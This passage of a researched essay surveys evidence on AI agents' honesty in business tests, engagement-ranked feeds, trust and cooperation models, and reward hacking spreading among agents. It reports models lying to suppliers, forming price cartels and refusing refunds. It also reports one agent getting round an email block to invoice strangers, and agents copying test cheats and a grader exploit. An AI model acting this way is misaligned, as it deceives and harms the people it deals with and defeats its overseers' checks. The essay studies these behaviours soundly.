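In September, Andon Labs tested three newer models, each in six solo runs and four arena games. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of them colluded. Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. But all three new models deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed it had made the number up.

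Opus 5.5, for instance, multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old distributor had charged those lower prices. In another run, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda, when it was paying $1.35 and its current supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, kept goods that a supplier had forgotten to charge for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers, and refused most refunds.

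### Whether dishonesty earns more

Some press reports linked Opus 5's dishonesty to its earnings. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes a record balance of $11,182 to a competitive simulation in which the model broke agreements with its rivals. That balance came from Opus 5's solo runs, and the model finished second in the competitive simulation.

The solo results show no simple relationship between honesty and money. The balances below are averages of five or six solo runs. The descriptions of conduct cover arena games as well.

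| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, joined price cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied about refunds, joined price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
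| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices to suppliers |

GPT-6 Astra earned the most and did not lie, so a capable agent can do well in this simulation without deceiving anyone. However, its lead over GPT-6 Sol is about $1,090, and Andon Labs gives a margin of error of about $1,070 for Astra's average alone, so the two may be equally good.

Honest models have also done better in the arena at times. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with what Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) calls clean tactics. The article relies on a post by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and had an interest in the result. In June, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. It finished behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5 never agreed to fix prices.

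Opus 4.8 is the main counterexample. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that it sometimes joined in price-fixing but showed none of the deception seen in recent Claude models, and that it earned much less than Opus 4.7. Part of the difference had causes other than honesty. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty and charged too much for Coke. It also earned considerably more when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning, which suggests that poor memory was part of the problem.

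Opus 4.8's weak negotiating is harder to interpret. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and inventing a rival offer is one way to do that. Lying did work in some deals. When Opus 5.5 falsely claimed to be paying $1.00 for a soda, the new supplier matched the price, which would save $350 on a thousand cans. It might have got a smaller discount if it had told the truth about what it was paying.

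So a particular lie can make a model money, even though the models that lie do not always earn more. The models differ in skill as well as honesty, and skill seems to matter more in these results. A better test would run the same model many times with and without a strict rule against lying, and compare the balances. The result would still apply only to markets like this one, where suppliers seldom check claims and management never punishes anyone.

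### Simulated customers and real ones

The agents in Vending-Bench often realise that their customers and suppliers are not real, so an agent that lies to them might be more careful with real people. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

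Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it suspected the simulation would punish collusion, and Andon Labs thought fear of the consequences explained its restraint better than ethics did. A model like that could behave worse in a real business where it expected nobody to check, so we can't assume that simulations always exaggerate misconduct. At AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, Andon Labs acknowledged that models behave differently in simulation and proposed either more realistic simulations or real-world tests.

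Earnings in simulation don't reliably carry over to real businesses either. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines that its agents ran in the offices of AI companies and related firms. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that agents that could outperform people in simulation did much worse with human customers. A strategy that makes money from simulated suppliers, whether honest or not, may therefore fail with real ones.

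Andon Labs has since let newer models start real businesses. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each opened five businesses, with $1,000 for each. All 15 lost money. Astra lost an average of $89 per business and sold nothing, Fable lost $203 but made 11 of the 12 sales, and Neon lost $256 and made the other sale. Faisal (2026) adds in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Neon twice gave false birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false date, calling it "a false statement about identity". Neon was the least honest model and lost the most, but three days and one sale are far too little to show that dishonesty was the reason.

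The rules of that test forbade unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. A few months earlier, Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, had run a test without such limits. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the company gave each of seven models $300, a computer, a bank account, 72 hours and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Together the models sent 2,797 emails and billed strangers for $12,431, but the only money they took in was $5 that one model paid itself.

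Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent nearly all of the invoices. It had set up a service that checked software for faults, and emailed free reports to people who had not asked for them. When its email provider blocked it, it used the payment company Stripe to email 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each. It considered whether this was too aggressive but decided that an invoice was "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs halted the run after complaints and cancelled every invoice. In Bottleneck Labs' earlier test, *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent with an existing iPhone app had also lied and sent spam. It gained five users and lost $447.

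These tests are good evidence that agents told only to make money will sometimes mistreat real people. They don't show that mistreating people is profitable, but the agents ran their businesses so badly that the tests were unlikely to show this even if it were true. The two companies used different models as well as different rules, so the better behaviour in Andon Labs' test may not be due to its rules.

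The agents also did harm without making any money from it. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and sent them offers to rewrite their CVs. The job seekers had posted their details so that employers could reach them, and trusted strangers to use the addresses for that purpose. One complained publicly of getting about three of these emails a day. If enough job seekers respond by hiding their addresses, honest employers will also struggle to reach them.

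## Feeds ranked for engagement

Social media companies optimise for people's reactions on a far larger scale than any of these tests. Facebook and X hold more posts than anyone could read, so software decides which ones each user sees first. It predicts how likely the user is to click on, reply to, share or otherwise react to each post, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The industry calls these reactions engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) explains that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

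A simple way to combine such predictions is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share)

The predictions depend on the user and the post, but the company chooses the weights. In this invented example, the last three columns give each post's score, multiplied by 100, under different weights for clicks, replies and shares.

| Post | Click | Reply | Share | Weights 1, 1, 1 | Weights 1, 10, 5 | Weights 1, 1, 10 |
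|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper report on the town budget | 20% | 1% | 2% | 23 | 40 | 41 |
| Friend's photos of a new puppy | 15% | 4% | 1% | 20 | 60 | 29 |
| Insult aimed at the other party's voters | 8% | 6% | 4% | 18 | 88 | 54 |

With equal weights, the budget report comes first and the insult last. If a reply counts ten times as much as a click and a share five times as much, the order reverses. If only shares get extra weight, the insult still comes first, but the report moves ahead of the puppy. None of the weights is for hostility. The insult ranks first because it provokes replies, and an outraged reply counts as much as a friendly one.

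The company could subtract points for hostility, but the penalty, like Kuipers's trust term, has to be large enough to change the result. With the middle set of weights, the insult still ranks first after a 20-point penalty but drops to second after a 40-point one.

Engagement is a proxy objective. It supports the company's advertising business and serves as evidence of what users want, assuming people engage with what they want to see. But people often react on impulse to things they wouldn't choose on reflection. Surveys would give the company different evidence, but users seldom answer them, whereas the software records every click.

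### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to see how far engagement departs from what people say they want. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

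Political tweets chosen by the engagement ranking expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies than those in the chronological feed. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings usually vary. The engagement-ranked tweets also left readers feeling worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side. The difference in anger was larger, at 0.75 standard deviations.

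For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, they slightly preferred the engagement ranking's choices, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site.

When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted, the new feed was less angry and less hostile than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. As with flattering chatbots, the people harmed are not the ones giving the ratings. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without filling the feed with tweets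 from the reader's own side.

The 2025 *PNAS Nexus* study is good evidence of what the ranking selected but weaker evidence of lasting harm, because participants reported their feelings right after each tweet.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

A more direct test is to change how many hostile posts people see and measure their feelings afterwards. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US election campaign. They described the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published the results in 2025. The researchers worked without access to X's own systems, using a browser extension that intercepted each feed and reordered the posts.

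The researchers used a language model to check every political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and distrust of other people. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

For the first three days of the ten-day experiment, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut their exposure by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, it inserted extra hostile posts at random positions, which raised exposure by 23%. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were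 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare the size of each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties.

The first estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted after the experiment ended. But about three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few of them guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

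Neither experiment significantly changed how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted posts, although a larger study might have detected small changes. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. Political posts overall got more engagement than other posts, so a ranking that promotes political posts to increase engagement may also promote hostile ones.

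### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

Larger experiments during the 2020 US election had found no such change in feelings. Meta worked with academics to alter the Facebook and Instagram feeds of users who agreed to take part. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for three months. People spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, while Facebook users saw less uncivil language. Participants' hostility towards the other party did not change measurably. According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, their trust in the media and political institutions did not change measurably either.

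Other experiments in the project gave similar results. In one, removing reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 Facebook users had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions (Princeton SPIA, 2023). In July 2026, the collaboration reported that removing untrustworthy sources did not measurably change beliefs either. But most users had rarely seen such sources, so removing them could not have changed the average feed much. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, warns that technology companies may use the finding to clear themselves of blame.

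### Why the results differ

Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of one kind of post and left most of the feed alone, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes all of it. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil language but added political content, and these two changes could have had opposite effects on how people felt about the other party.

The Meta experiments also couldn't rule out small effects. Tom Cunningham's analysis, summarised in the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, puts the effect on hostility between parties at less than 0.03 standard deviations after six weeks. Nationally, this hostility had grown by 1.1 standard deviations. An increase of 0.03 every six weeks would add up to that in a little over four years. Nobody has shown that the effect accumulates like this, but such a short experiment can't exclude it.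 Cunningham concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media had contributed substantially to polarisation, though he sees other reasons to doubt that it did.

Meta also changed its ordinary feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during this period. Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking. This affects what we can conclude from the study about misinformation, but it is less clear that it hid an effect on hostility. Guess and colleagues stand by their results, according to Tech Policy Press'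 *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* (2024).

Turning off a ranked feed may also fail to undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users to either X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction and led them to follow more conservative activists. Users who switched the ranking off kept following the accounts they had found through it, and their views did not move back. Those who started on the ranked feed and those who started on the chronological one had chosen their feeds before the experiment, so the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

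This could explain why the Meta experiments found no change in political opinions. It does not explain why they found no change in hostility, because even switching the ranking on had no significant effect on hostility in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. The kind of posts each experiment removed seems a better explanation for the difference in hostility.

None of these experiments also measures how ranking may change what people write. Politicians and journalists who want attention have a reason to post whatever ranks highly, and those posts then appear in chronological feeds too. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people gives these writers no reason to post differently.

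### Five alternative rankings

The largest independent test of different rankings ran on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 Americans over about six months around the 2024 election. Each participant got the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives, three of which the researchers chose through a competition.

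One alternative promoted posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning. A second did the same and also demoted insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, and a fourth added reliable news. The fifth replaced political and social posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties. An asterisk in the table marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

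| Ranking | Hostility between parties (SD) | Social trust (SD) | User experience (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote constructive posts | −0.015 | +0.025 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Also demote toxic posts | −0.042* | +0.097* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.041 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Add news | −0.044* | +0.068 | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| Appeal to both parties | −0.011 | +0.078 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
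| All five combined | −0.027* | +0.062* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

The combined fall in hostility was 0.027 standard deviations, which is within Cunningham's limit for the Meta experiments, so the two sets of results need not conflict. As part of this, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one fell by about 1.5 degrees, though this was significant only at the 10% level. The alternatives had no significant effect on support for political violence or empathy with the other party.

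Stray and colleagues also asked whether most people can be trusted, a standard question about social trust. The other experiments on X had focused on hostility or political opinions, and the Meta experiments had asked about trust in institutions. Hostility differs from distrust, since people can dislike the other party's voters and still expect them to stop at a red light.

Social trust rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. This is the most direct evidence so far that a feed's ranking can affect trust in people in general, but it is weak, because trust was one of several secondary outcomes and only 3,739 people completed the final survey. The question's scale also runs from 0 for "most people can be trusted" to 100 for "you can't be too careful", so higher answers mean less trust. The researchers presumably reversed the scale before reporting a rise in trust, but they don't mention doing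 so when they describe the measure.

The team announced its results under the title *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. The claim about engagement holds for X, where people spent more time, but they spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit. Total time across the three platforms fell by about 2%, a change significant only at the 10% level. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes.

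### Ranking for approval from both parties

The ranking that favoured posts with appeal to both parties is a version of what researchers call bridging. A bridging ranking gives a post a high score only if both groups approve of it, whereas an ordinary ranking can do so when one group loves the post and the other hates it. X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts, works on a similar principle.

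In this experiment, a language model estimated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. A post qualified only if both scores were at least 3, and the lower score determined its priority. Suppose the insult in the earlier example scores 5 for one party and 1 for the other, while the budget report scores 3 for each. Both average 3, but only the report qualifies, because the insult's lower score is 1.

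Hostility barely changed, and the rise in social trust was significant only at the 10% level. Participants did not report significantly worse experiences, but they spent half a minute less on X each day, about a sixth of their usual time there. The ranking that demoted toxic posts did better on both hostility and trust, and increased time on X. However, the differences between the two rankings are too small to establish which is better for trust.

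Stray and colleagues did not systematically check the language model's estimates against the opinions of real Democrats and Republicans, so the result may reflect this version more than bridging in general. They expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and because writers would start to adapt to the ranking. But writers might also learn to satisfy the language model without appealing to both parties. Because the score counts only the estimated opinions of Democrats and Republicans, a post that insults some other group could still rank highly if both parties enjoyed it.

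## How exploitation lowers cooperation among others

The feed experiments measured how people felt about one another, but not whether they would still cooperate. For Kuipers's larger claim to hold, an agent that exploits some people must also make people less cooperative with others who have done nothing wrong. The public goods game is a simple economic model of how this can happen. In it, the members of a group decide how much to pay into a shared pot.

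In one version, four players each receive 20 tokens. The experimenter multiplies whatever the players put in the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so the person who gave it loses 0.6 while the group gains 0.6. If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens. If one player gives nothing and the others give everything, the free-rider ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each.

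Suppose the free-rider never contributes. The other three give everything in the first round, and after that each gives the group's average contribution from the previous round. Their contributions fall by a quarter each round.

| Round | Each of the three gives | Each of the three gets | Free-rider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 15 | 23 | 38 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 22.3 | 33.5 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 21.7 | 30.1 |
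| 7 | 3.6 | 20.7 | 24.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 20.3 | 21.8 |

None of the three has cheated the others, but each now gives the other two almost nothing. This happens because a player can't withhold tokens from the free-rider without also withholding them from everyone else. If the three could play without the free-rider, they could give everything and get 32 tokens each.

The free-rider eventually loses too. From the fourth round on, it earns less each round than the 32 tokens it would have earned under full cooperation, and after seven rounds its total is also lower. An agent that counts only the current round would still free-ride.

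### Conditional cooperators

Economists call people conditional cooperators if they contribute more when others do. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, studied why contributions tend to decline over time. They measured people's willingness to cooperate in one experiment, then used those results and what people expected others to give to explain their contributions in a repeated game. Preferences varied a good deal. Most people were not selfish, but many wanted to give somewhat less than others gave, and this was enough for contributions in a group to eventually fall to zero.

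If all four players give 90% of the previous round's average, contributions fall by a tenth each round even though nobody free-rides. If a player who gives nothing replaces one of them, contributions fall by about a third each round. An exploiter can therefore speed up a decline that would have happened anyway.

The simulations complicate Kuipers's chain, in which victims withdraw trust and then cooperate less. Contributions declined because of how much people wanted to give compared with others, and the decline did not require a change in what they expected others to give. A fall in contributions is therefore not evidence that trust fell first. Binmore, by contrast, thinks players are unlearning a habit from ordinary life. Removing a free-rider should slow the decline if players are conditional cooperators, but make much less difference if they are learning to look after themselves.

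### Trust as checking less often

A player can cooperate without trusting a partner, by checking everything the partner does. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) therefore separates trust from cooperation. It models trust as a decision to check less often, which saves effort. Luhmann similarly thought that trust saves effort. For example, a customer who doesn't trust an online shop's sales software has to look up every product it recommends.

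In the basic set-up, two players meet for an average of 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player gets 1 point when both cooperate, 2 for defecting against a cooperator, −1 for cooperating with a defector and 0 when both defect. A player who finds out what the partner did loses 0.25 points.

Tit for tat has to check its partner's move every round, which lowers its payoff. A trusting cooperator starts the same way, but once its partner has cooperated three times, it keeps cooperating and checks only a quarter of the time. If it catches the partner defecting, it goes back to tit for tat for the rest of the game. A trust exploiter cooperates for the first three rounds and then always defects. The population also includes players who always cooperate and players who always defect.

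With these numbers, two tit-for-tat players earn 37.5 points each over 50 rounds, and two trusting cooperators earn about 46 each. An exploiter who meets a trusting cooperator defects successfully about four times and earns only about 10 points. Its victim loses 4 points to the defections and nearly 11 to the extra checking it does once it no longer trusts its partner.

Han and colleagues then let players copy one another, and successful strategies were more likely to spread. Trusting cooperators were the most common type when players lost up to about 0.3 points per check. Adding the two trust-based strategies to the population usually raised cooperation, even when the loss per check was large.

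Exploiters did best in short relationships with a lot at stake. In games of about 20 rounds with payoffs a thousand times larger, they were by far the most common type, and trusting cooperators almost vanished. Cooperation was still higher than it would have been without exploiters and trusting cooperators, because exploiters still cooperate for three rounds. Trust lowered cooperation when checking reduced payoffs only slightly but trusting players rarely checked. Exploiters then spread by taking advantage of trusting players, whereas tit-for-tat players would have caught them.

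Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, extended the model to other games. Trust raised cooperation most where the temptation to defect was strong. It made little difference in assurance games, where players want to cooperate as long as their partner does, because players who always cooperate do well without checking what their partner did. But when players sometimes defected by mistake, trust helped in those games too. A trusting player often doesn't notice a mistake and carries on cooperating, while two tit-for-tat players can retaliate against each other for many rounds.

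In both models, a betrayed player becomes wary only of the player who betrayed them. Exploitation affects other players only when they copy the most successful strategy. The models therefore explain how exploiters can multiply, but not how one exploiter could make its victims distrust other people.

### How long the damage lasts

Neither model lets a player regain trust in a partner who has betrayed it. Perret and colleagues consider this a limitation, since people do repair relationships. Allowing for repair might increase cooperation, but it would also give exploiters another chance. Repeated exploitation might not benefit them, though, because they would have to behave well for a long time before each new betrayal.

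The public goods game shows why cooperation can be slow to recover. Suppose the free-rider reforms after the tenth round and gives all 20 tokens from then on. The others still match the previous round's average, so each gives about 1 token in the next round, then 6, 9 and 12. The gap between their contributions and the full 20 tokens shrinks by a quarter each round, the same rate at which contributions fell. For the first three rounds, the reformed player gets less than the 20 tokens it could have kept. If the others give only 90% of the average, their contributions level off at about 14 tokens each.

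Some kinds of trust may recover faster than others. Allen, Kizilcec and Redish (2026), in *A mechanistic model of trust based on neural information processing*, propose that trust can come from reasoning about consequences, from social bonds or from habit, and that people learn each in a different way. Someone who learns that the law will punish a cheat can reason at once that a deal is now safer, but a habit of trusting takes practice. If this is right, a new law could bring customers back to a market long before they stop feeling wary. The researchers base their proposal on studies of how the brain makes decisions, and do not estimate how long trust takes to recover.

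### Reputation and the judgements of language models

Reputation can carry the effects of a betrayal to people who never met the betrayer. Suppose Ann refuses to help Ben and gets a bad name, so Carl refuses to help Ann. If observers hold every refusal against the person who made it, Carl gets a bad name too and Dana refuses to help him, although only Ann did anything wrong. If observers excuse refusals to help someone with a bad name, Carl keeps his good name and Dana has no reason to refuse him.

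Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, tested which rule language models follow when judging whether someone is good or bad. They gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of a person helping or refusing to help someone who already had a good or bad reputation, and asked them to label that person good or bad. Nearly all the models approved of helping people with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing them, but their judgments differed when the person in need of help had a bad reputation.

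The researchers then simulated a population of 100 people who judge one another by a single rule and copy whichever behaviour brings the greatest benefit. The recipient of help gained five times what the helper lost by giving it. The last column shows how often people helped when everyone agreed on each person's reputation.

| Rule | Helping someone with a bad name | Refusing someone with a bad name | Cooperation |
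|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most of the language models fell between image score and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing, which supports more cooperation. Only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

The ranking changed when people formed their own opinions of one another without sharing them. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's judgements then fell almost to zero, because people who disagree about who deserves punishment also disagree about whether a refusal was justified. Cooperation held up better under rules close to image score, because they ignore the other person's reputation. When Pires and colleagues told several models to maximise cooperation, all moved towards image score, which is safer when opinions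 differ but produces less cooperation than simple standing when everyone agrees.

The simulation assumes that everyone consults the same model and fully accepts its verdict. No people took part, so the results show what could happen if language models set a society's norms, not that they already do. Real chatbots may also produce more disagreement than the simulation allows for. If they side with the user, as the models tested by Cheng and colleagues often did, each person in a quarrel could hear that the other was at fault. Pires and colleagues also tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Grok 2.

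### People who exploit machines

AI agents can also lower cooperation because people exploit them. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played a single game with either a person or an AI agent. The AI agents cooperated as often as people had in the same position. The table gives the share of participants who cooperated in five of the experiments.

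| Game | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 43% | 22% |

The second player in the trust game already knew that the partner had taken a risk, and could either split the gains equally or keep everything. In the reciprocity game, the partner had taken a risk with nothing extra to gain. The difference in Stag Hunt, where defecting against a cooperator brings no gain, could be due to chance. The other four experiments repeated the trust game and Chicken with different descriptions of the AI. The result held in the trust game, but the effect in Chicken was weaker.

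In the trust game, 83% of second players expected the AI agent to cooperate, about the same as the 79% who expected it of a person, so distrust does not explain these results. Participants in the reciprocity game felt much less guilty about exploiting an AI agent than a person.

The tendency to cooperate less with AI agents than with people may not hold in every country. In the Japanese trust game reported in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 56% of second players cooperated with an AI agent and 66% with a person, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both games, Japanese participants who exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The American figures come from the 2021 experiments, so they are not a new test of the original finding.

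*The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, which found that people tend to act more selfishly when some of the other players are artificial. It also describes an experiment in which groups of six had to avoid a shared loss. Groups with three AI agents avoided it no better than all-human groups, even though the agents had succeeded in earlier tests. However, people in the mixed groups earned more.

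None of this research tested whether people who exploit machines go on to treat other people worse. Karpus and colleagues suggest that this could happen if people were often unsure whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. Ophelia Deroy, one of the researchers, gives a more direct example in LMU's press release *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*. If no driver lets self-driving cars join the traffic, the cars will cause jams.

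Making machines more generous may not increase cooperation. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 people play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner before each round. People cooperated less with AI agents that always cooperated than with other people. They matched the rate for human partners only with "fair" agents, which usually cooperated but slightly favoured their own interests and sometimes broke a promise. This is a problem for Kuipers's trust term, because an agent that gives it a large enough weight also cooperates whatever its partner does.

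People cooperated least with AI agents that were selfish and often broke their promises. Since they met a new agent every round, they probably came to judge each one by those before it. An exploitative system could therefore make people less cooperative with more honest systems.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams, and one agent's cheating can spread to the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would always fail it. Their instructions prohibited writing code specifically to pass a test and required them to report any task they could not complete.

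When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of members' work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves.

Agents could also start cheating without an example to follow. A single sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. Passing the tests had become the goal, as with the proxies described earlier.

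Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of agents were cheating. Warnings from honest agents kept this to 12%. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents still cheated if the record did not show whether the work had passed, compared with 82% if it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

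A similar case arose at Google DeepMind, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). A hundred agents working together on 71 open mathematics problems had correctly solved 37 when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the exploit had spread through their shared library and the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

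Agents did not always keep cheating. When those in Vaid's networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, so the rates may not apply to other models.

The agents in these experiments were copying a cheat rather than withdrawing trust from it, either because they took its success as a sign that cheating was allowed or because it showed them a method that worked. This resembles the way exploiters spread in Han and colleagues' model, and it could damage a shared project even if nobody's trust changed.

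### Enforcement and whole societies

Cook, Hardin and Levi argue that much cooperation rests on enforcement rather than trust, and Kuipers replies that they define trust too narrowly. Allen and colleagues also define trust broadly, so someone who makes a deal because the law would punish cheating is still showing trust.

The evolutionary models are more useful than definitions for judging how much cooperation would survive a loss of trust, because players using tit for tat cooperate without trusting anyone. In the 50-round game, they earn about a fifth less than players who cooperate on trust, because they check constantly. Tit for tat becomes rare as the payoff lost to checking grows. Cook, Hardin and Levi are therefore most likely to be right where cheating is easy to detect. Fines can help there, though they may make people less willing to cooperate without them.

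Cooperation also breaks down outside the laboratory, and Fischbacher and Gächter give the exhaustion of common resources and damage to the environment as examples. But people there can often leave a group, exclude a cheat or ask a regulator to step in, and the four players could do none of these. A single free-rider also has less effect in a larger group. If everyone else matches the average, one free-rider in a group of 100 reduces contributions by 1% per round, and it takes 25 to reduce them by a quarter. A single dishonest firm might therefore do little harm to a large society, but an AI system that millions of people use could act as the free-rider in many groups at once.

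There is good evidence that people and AI agents respond to how others in their group behave, but much weaker evidence that being exploited by an AI system makes people less cooperative with one another. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing the second claim. Their selfish agents repeatedly broke promises to people, but those people never played with another person afterwards.

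## Targets and penalties in firms and public agencies

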